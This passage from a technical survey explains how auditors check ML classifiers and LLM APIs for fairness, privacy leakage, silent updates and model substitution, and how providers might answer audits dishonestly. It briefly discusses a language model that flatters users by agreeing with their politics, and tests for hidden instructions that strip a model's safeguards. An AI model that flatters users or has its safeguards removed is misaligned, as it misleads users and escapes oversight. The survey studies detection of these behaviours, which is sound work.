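With $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, each record keeps its true value with probability $p = 75\%$ and is flipped otherwise. If the model flagged 20% of patients, $0.75 \times 20\% + 0.25 \times 80\% = 35\%$ of the noisy records show a flag. The auditor knows $p$ and can calculate the original share as $(0.35-0.25)/0.50 = 20\%$. The correction works for averages but doesn't reveal which patients had a flag.

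In tests on two census datasets, P2NIA usually measured fairness much more accurately than black-box queries did. However, the black-box auditor was unusually ill-informed and chose every attribute at random from its possible values. The main results also use a weak privacy setting, $\varepsilon = 10$, at which the noise changes only about one in 22,000 two-valued entries. The estimates became less accurate with stronger privacy. P2NIA also depends on the vendor's honesty, since the vendor produces all the data.

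### Privacy audits under shift

The choice of population also matters for audits that measure how much a model reveals about its training data. In a membership inference attack, the auditor uses the model's outputs to guess whether a particular record was in the training set. Guesses much better than chance show that the model leaks private information, unless the records known to be outside the training set come from another population. In that case, the auditor may only be detecting the difference between the populations.

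Suppose the attack's score depends on age alone and averages 0.8 for young patients and 0.6 for old ones. If 80% of the training patients are young but only 40% of the outside patients are, the training patients average 0.76 and the outside patients 0.68. The model appears to leak membership, but the gap comes entirely from age. Weighting the outside patients' average score in each age group by the training patients' age mix raises their overall average to 0.76, and the apparent leak disappears.

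Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) extend this correction to images and text in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing without Retraining*. They use a pretrained network to turn each record into features, then learn from the outside records how the score depends on those features. They can then predict the scores that outside records from the training population would have had. The correction assumes that outside records with the same features have the same distribution of scores in both populations, much as covariate shift assumes a stable $p(y \mid x)$.

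It also has to extrapolate when the training population contains kinds of records that are missing outside. To estimate the resulting error, Yang and colleagues repeat the exercise using only outside records. They learn from the records least like the training data, predict the scores of those more like it, and measure how much the audit overstates the leakage. They use this to estimate the overstatement at the full distance between the two populations, then subtract it. They report more stable estimates than uncorrected audits on several image and language datasets. The method needs only black-box access to the model, but the auditor must get records known to be in the training set from the vendor or a leak.

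### Repeating the same inputs

If a hospital's error rate rises, its patients or the vendor's model may have changed. To test the model alone, an auditor can save a set of inputs with the model's outputs and send the same inputs again later. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference in the outputs means the vendor has changed the model or the software around it.

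The number of saved inputs determines how small a change the auditor can notice. If an update changes the decision for 2% of patients, 100 randomly chosen records have an 87% chance of including at least one affected patient. If none of 300 answers has changed, the auditor can be 95% confident that the update affects fewer than 1% of such records. Records with scores near the decision threshold are more sensitive because a small change in score can reverse the decision.

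Language models are harder to check because many give different answers to the same prompt. Even when the user turns off deliberate randomness, the model's output probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing. An auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use APIs that return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens (words or parts of words). Their method, LT, sends the single letter "x" and requests one token. It repeats this several times in each of two periods and averages each token's log-probability in each period, which gives $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ for token $i$. With $k$ tokens, the difference between the periods is

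$$S = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\big|$$

To judge whether $S$ is larger than chance would explain, LT shuffles the responses between the periods many times and recalculates it.

The benchmark for LT used 290 altered versions of five open models, made by further training, adding noise to the weights or removing some weights. LT's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method that repeats 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for MET, which compares longer responses. The confidence intervals of LT and the algebra questions overlap, so LT's main advantage is its price. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with LT, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with MET. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so collecting the ten responses that the benchmark used for each period would take ten hours.

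Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which a user might expect to stay the same. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. LT cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and in one case the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the log-probabilities that LT needs.

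### Detecting small changes from text alone

A later method, B3IT, detects changes without log-probabilities (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It searches for "border inputs", which are prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely.

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's choices are. If the model's raw scores for two tokens differ by $\delta$, it chooses the higher-scoring one at temperature $T$ with probability

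$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

At a border input, $\delta$ is zero and both tokens have a probability of 50%. Suppose an update changes $\delta$ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, one token's probability rises to 50.25%, which would take roughly 300,000 queries to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the model almost always gives that token. If one token is far ahead to begin with, a low temperature instead hides the update from the auditor, because the model gives that token both before and after.

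B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. In theory, exact ties between tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations in the calculations make them common enough to find. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. It uses five because a single input with two equally likely tokens gives three identical answers a quarter of the time even if the model is unchanged, while all five do so by chance only 0.1% of the time.

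B3IT detected changes to nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. MET's AUC was only 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two others because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. In a separate test, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. To count as lasting, a change had to persist for at least four days, which reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

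### Checking whether a provider serves the advertised model

LT and B3IT detect changes since the first measurement, so they miss a substitution if the provider was already using a cheaper model at that time. To catch this, an auditor has to compare the endpoint with the genuine model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checks whether an API serves the genuine model by comparing its responses with those of a copy run on the auditor's own computer, which is possible only for models with public weights. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API once and to the local copy 100 times. The local copy then scores every response by how unlikely its tokens are. If 30 of the 100 local responses to a prompt score lower than the API's response, the API's response has a rank of 0.30. If the API serves the same model, every rank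 between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so clustered ranks are evidence of a substitute.

They simulated providers that used an altered model for anywhere from none to all of their requests, and averaged the test's detection rate over that range. The average was 39–64% for models that store each weight in 4 bits, a common way to save memory, and 5–13% for 8-bit versions. It was 86–90% for hidden instructions that remove a model's safeguards.

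An honest provider can also fail such a test, because providers choose their own temperature settings, default instructions and penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, raises each test's threshold until none of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations triggers it too often. With these thresholds and 200 API requests, neither the rank-based test nor MET ever detected a provider that used another model for 10% of requests.

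The company's own method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of responses, to remove the effect of the provider's settings. For each response it then calculates

$$z = \frac{\text{surprise under the genuine model} - \text{expected surprise}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

and counts those with $z$ above 3. A change of settings makes all responses somewhat more or less surprising, whereas a substitute adds a few that the genuine model would hardly ever write. At 10% substitution, the method detected the main substitute in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and the type of request. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints considered honest. In one setting, it never detected the previous version of the same model at 10% substitution. The company tested its own product, and the method still needs the genuine model's weights.

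When a model's weights are secret, an auditor can use the developer's official API as the standard. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check resellers. The method collects obscure factual questions with numerical answers and keeps those that the official model always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. The auditor then asks the reseller's model these questions and counts the answers that differ from the official model's.

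The official model's answers occasionally differ from its earlier ones, so KBF raises an alarm only if there are more mismatches than this would explain. With 200 questions and an upper limit of 15% for the official model's own mismatch rate, KBF raises an alarm at about 40 mismatches. In the paper's measurements, other models failed to match 21–56% of such answers, which would be 42 to 112 out of 200.

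Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions by cheaper or similarly priced models. Their audit raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models, but a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would also raise none in 16 checks about one time in 20. When they audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, 7 failed. One audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

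| Method | What the auditor reads | What else the auditor needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT | Log-probabilities | An earlier measurement | $0.14 a year, one request an hour |
| B3IT | First token | An earlier measurement | $2.20 a year, 15 requests an hour |
| Rank-based test | Text | The genuine model's weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local responses |
| API-TAIL | Text | The genuine model's weights | 200 requests (under $0.16) and 2–8 minutes on a GPU |
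| KBF | Text | Access to the official API | About $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra |

A hospital that needs to know about every update should use LT if it can get log-probabilities, and B3IT otherwise. Both may raise an alarm when the provider changes only its hardware. KBF and API-TAIL tolerate such changes and provide better evidence for an accusation of fraud, but they may miss a small update that affects the hospital's task.

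### Separating a changed model from changed patients

None of these tests measures whether a change does harm, which takes labelled cases. An auditor who works with a hospital can combine both kinds of evidence:

1. At the start, run the model on a reference set of labelled patients and save the inputs and outputs.
2. At regular intervals, send the same inputs again. If the outputs differ, the model has changed, and the labels show whether it has become better or worse on these patients.
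3. Collect outcomes for a random sample of current patients and run the current model on them. Compare the error with the current model's error on the reference set. The difference comes from the patients.

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 patients and the error on it was 11% at the start. After an update it is 15%, and among 500 current patients it is 21%. The increase splits into two parts:

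$$21\% - 11\% = \underbrace{(15\% - 11\%)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(21\% - 15\%)}_{\text{patients}}$$

The auditor can measure the model's part quite precisely because the patients are the same both times. If the update made 60 answers wrong and corrected 20, the 4-point increase in the error rate has a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 for two separate samples of 1,000. The patients' part has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Weighting the reference records to resemble current patients can show how much of the patients' part covariate shift would explain.

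The split also depends on which model is used to measure the effect of the change in patients. If the old model had an error of 14% on current patients, for example, the change in patients would account for 3 points instead of 6. The auditor usually can't check this after the vendor has withdrawn the old model. A hospital that saves the model's output for every patient before an update can make the comparison later, once the outcomes are known.

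The auditor should send the saved records directly to the vendor's API, because a fault in the hospital's software could otherwise look like a change in the model. The same record can also get a different answer if the vendor uses test-time adaptation, since the model then depends on the patients it has recently processed. An auditor who can only query the model can carry out the second step on any saved inputs, but needs the hospital's patients and outcomes for the third.

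### Fairness after a model update

A fairness audit can become outdated as soon as the vendor updates the model. One way to prevent this is to require the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the audited cases. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) criticise this rule, which comes from earlier work by Yan and Zhang. That work uses enough cases to nearly reconstruct the model, so an update that keeps the same answers on all of them can hardly change the model.

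Ajarra and Basu require only that the fairness measure stay the same. A vendor could replace a classifier that flags 20% of men and 20% of women with one that flags the same shares but entirely different people. Demographic parity (which Ajarra and Basu call statistical parity) would still be perfect. This gives the vendor much more freedom, but the audit doesn't show that the new model is as accurate as the old one.

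In this setting, the vendor gives the auditor a sample of cases with the current model's answers and describes the class of models that the next version will come from. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the current one is. A class is weakly auditable if the auditor can use a limited number of cases to find one model in it whose fairness is as close as possible to the current model's. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can identify all such models, so the vendor can choose freely among them.

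Ajarra and Basu prove that every finite class is auditable in both senses, but that some infinite classes are not. They introduce the SP dimension, a measure of a class's complexity that determines how many cases a weak audit needs. Its role is similar to that of the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class of models is to learn.

The theory is most useful for approving updates in advance. After an update, an auditor can measure parity again. If the model flags about 20% of each group, measuring the difference to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,370 people from each group. The auditor doesn't need their outcomes, because parity depends only on the model's decisions. But the people must come from the population that the model now serves. If that population has changed, parity can change even without an update, as it did for the Californian income model.

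## Whether query access is enough for an audit (from 2024)

Few of the audits in the previous section relied on queries alone, and researchers disagree about how much more access a provider should have to give. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have the weights and the developer's records whenever a lot is at stake. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum to grant and proposes a statistical test for when an auditor needs more. Cen and Alur agree that queries are sometimes insufficient, so the two papers differ mainly over who has to justify the additional access.

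### The argument for more than queries

Queries can reveal some of a model's failures, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can rule out others. The auditor also has to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access helps with both problems. An auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input would make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to check whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

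To show what internal signals add, Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect more conversations in which the model doesn't flatter the user. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal signals whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter users this way. It isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

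They also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, code, documentation and internal test results. These can reveal the cause of a problem, such as training data that came from an unrepresentative group of people. To limit leaks, a developer could run the auditor's analyses on its own servers without releasing the weights, or host auditors on site under confidentiality agreements.

### The argument for queries as the minimum

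Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the trained model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the trained model gives direct evidence about the product in use. For example, the warfarin models had about the same error for White and Asian patients, even though they were trained mostly on White patients. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on different models.

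The results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the provider answers auditors as it answers everyone else. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the match is guaranteed, and they list protection against manipulation among the open problems.

They treat the audit as a hypothesis test to decide when queries are insufficient. The auditor states the requirement, the available evidence, the assumptions about how that evidence was produced, and the acceptable rate of false accusations. If no decision rule can separate compliant from non-compliant models well enough under these conditions, the auditor needs more evidence.

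The test result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator allows an error of at most 15%, and the disease classifier is wrong about 65 of 500 current patients, or 13%. If the regulator presumes compliance, the classifier passes. If the regulator presumes non-compliance and accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad classifier, the vendor must show that the error is below 15%. The upper bound is 15.5%, so the classifier fails. With the same measured error, the vendor would need about 770 patients to pass.

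The presumption also affects how much data the vendor wants to share. With 100 patients and a presumption of compliance, even a measured error of 20% would not fail the classifier, so the vendor benefits from supplying few records. If the classifier is instead presumed non-compliant, the vendor benefits from supplying many.

### What each question about dataset shift needs

| Question | What the auditor needs |
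|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong about current patients? | Queries and target labels |
| Has the relation between record and outcome changed? | Labelled records from both populations |
| What class frequencies do the scores assume? | Documentation |
| Did a software fault alter the records? | Logs |
| Did the developer train on too few old patients? | Training data or documentation |
| Does the model depend on something a new scanner would change? | Queries with altered images if the auditor suspects the feature; weights to search for others |
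| Could a method such as TENT adapt the model? | Weights |

When a model is already used on a population, an auditor needs outcome labels more than the model's weights. In the smoking town, an auditor could detect the higher error with queries and a few hundred outcomes, but not with only the weights, the code and every training record.

Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger for populations the model hasn't been used on yet. Nobody has labels from them, so the auditor has to find out what the model relies on. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them looks accurate until the background changes. An auditor can test for this with edited images if they suspect it, but otherwise they may need the weights to find it.

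Documents help with a narrower set of problems, such as finding the training prevalence that a hospital needs to correct scores, or detecting underrepresentation too mild to show up in queries.

### When the provider answers auditors differently

A provider that can recognise audit queries can answer them differently from ordinary ones. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) show how few answers the provider must change to mislead an auditor. If an audit covers 200 women and 200 men, two altered answers can hide a 1-point difference between the rates at which the model flags the two groups.

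An auditor can defend against this with check cases, whose genuine answers are already known, perhaps because a customer once sent them. If the provider alters a share $a$ of its answers and fails to recognise a check case with probability $q$, then $k$ check cases expose it with probability

$$1-(1-q\,a)^k$$

With two altered answers out of 400, five check cases and $q = 0.8$, this is only 2%.

Godinot and colleagues try to force the provider to alter more answers by hiding which ones count:

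1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The provider runs the model on the whole pool and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random part of the pool and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the provider which entries the auditor reads.

The provider now has to leave a safety margin, because the hidden selection may look worse than the pool as a whole. To pass with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to bring the difference in the pool below the audit's limit by

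$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the hidden selection.

The calculated detection rates are for a provider that has to hide half of its unfairness. With 50 check cases, keeping the selection secret raised the rate from 68% to 90% for racial differences in data on criminal defendants, and from 20% to 36% for gender differences in credit data. For a hate-speech dataset in which the smallest group made up 8% of the pool, the rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

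These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. In all seven settings examined, the formula's margin is larger than the limit. For racial differences, the margin is 11 points and the limit is 8. No provider could keep the difference that far below the limit, so the calculation assumes that the provider removes the whole difference instead of half, which doubles the share of altered answers. The formula's margin is enough to pass, but a smaller one could also work. A provider willing to accept a higher risk of failing could alter fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

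Retrieval takes about a millisecond per query for a database with room for a million yes-or-no answers. The provider does most of the computation, since it must run the model on the whole pool. The auditor still needs check cases and must make sure the pool resembles the people the model now serves.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an auditor that chooses queries from a pool of unlabelled cases and learns how the model treats members of different groups relative to each other, without reconstructing the model. The guarantee against manipulation assumes that the provider corrupts each comparison with probability below one half, so it doesn't cover a provider that falsifies most of them.

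An auditor could also, in principle, *detect* a dishonest answer directly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a detector on about 1,050 small artificial classifiers. An auditor of one commercial product would first have to assemble a comparable collection of models.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

An audit can also require more evaluations than the auditor can run. In an interactive proof, the model's owner does most of the evaluations and the auditor checks a few. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple version. Suppose an auditor selects 2,000 current patients, and the owner reports whether the classifier was right for each one. The reports imply an error rate of 11%. The auditor then repeats the evaluation on 100 of the patients, chosen at random.

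If the true error on the 2,000 is 14% or more, at least 3% of the reports are false, and the auditor finds at least one with probability

$$1-0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

Without the owner's help, measuring an error of about 13% to within 3 points takes about 480 labels. Measuring it to within 1.5 points takes about 1,900 labels, or 200 checks with the owner's help. The number of checks grows with $1/g$, where $g$ is the gap the auditor wants to detect, while the number of labels grows with $1/g^2$. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses such checks can improve on $1/g$ by more than a constant factor. The 2,000 patients are a sample, which adds an uncertainty of about 1.4 points.

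Someone still has to diagnose all 2,000 patients, and a vendor usually doesn't have their outcomes. With real data, the auditor must also collect the full sample of patients, since the owner could choose easy ones. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction removes this requirement.

Synthetic records reduce the work of an audit. If a public random number, such as a lottery result, determines the records after the model is fixed, the owner can run the model on them once and any number of auditors can check the results. However, the certificate applies only to the generator's population. If that population differs from the real one by a total variation distance of 1%, the overall error rate can be off by 1 point. For a group that makes up 20% of the synthetic records, the paper's bound allows a difference of about 11 points.

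Disagreement between experts also increases the number of checks an auditor needs. If the owner's doctors and the auditor's doctors give different diagnoses for 1% of patients, the method can't detect gaps of 2 points or less. For a gap of 3 points, the auditor needs roughly nine times as many checks as if the doctors always agreed.

| Arrangement | Owner's work | Auditor's work | What the auditor has to trust or verify |
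|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden selection from an agreed pool | Run the model on the whole pool | Retrieve part of the answers; supply check cases | The pool resembles current patients |
| Interactive proof with real patients | Evaluate the full sample | Collect the sample; repeat a few evaluations | The audited model is the one in use |
| Interactive proof with synthetic records | Evaluate a public set once | Repeat a few evaluations | The same, and the generator resembles current patients |
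| Remote analysis of the weights | Build and run a special API | Design the analyses | The API uses the model in use |

Interactive proofs expose false reports about a model, but not a provider that runs a different model for auditors. A hospital can reduce that risk by repeating the 100 evaluations through its ordinary account. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the model stays fixed, so every update requires a new certificate. A change in the patients also requires a new one, because the old certificate describes a population that the model no longer serves. P2NIA requires more trust than any of these methods, because the vendor supplies the data.

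### What the law grants

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the broadest access to public authorities. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where appropriate through an API or other remote tools. This provision allows API access to the data but doesn't grant a general right to query the model. Authorities can get source code only through a reasoned request, if they need it to assess compliance and if tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The Act therefore first gives authorities the records that Casper and colleagues want, but requires them to justify further access, much as Cen and Alur propose.

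Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which makes the provider largely responsible for noticing dataset shift after release. These rules will have little effect on high-risk systems for some time. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

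Private auditors have weaker rights, except for notified bodies, which are organisations that governments designate to assess certain products before sale. Notified bodies get access to the data and, as a last resort, to the trained model and its parameters. The Act gives no comparable right to a journalist or to an auditor hired by a hospital.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. According to Cen and Alur, the city's 2023 rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool. The rules require past data from the tool's use, which can sometimes come from other employers. An employer may then rely on an audit of applicants quite unlike its own, the same problem as with the Californian income model. The rules also require "statistically significant" results without specifying what the auditor should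 presume. A test that presumes fairness can produce significant evidence of bias but never of fairness.

Auditors may not get the data even when they have a legal right to it. Godinot and colleagues cite X, which the European Commission fined €120 million in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, as a platform that failed to provide required access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced AI systems still decide what access outsiders get, and that it is often only an API. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise describes full access for internal teams and queries for external researchers. A hospital can negotiate for more before it buys, including the class frequencies of the training data and advance notice of updates, which the vendor could easily provide.
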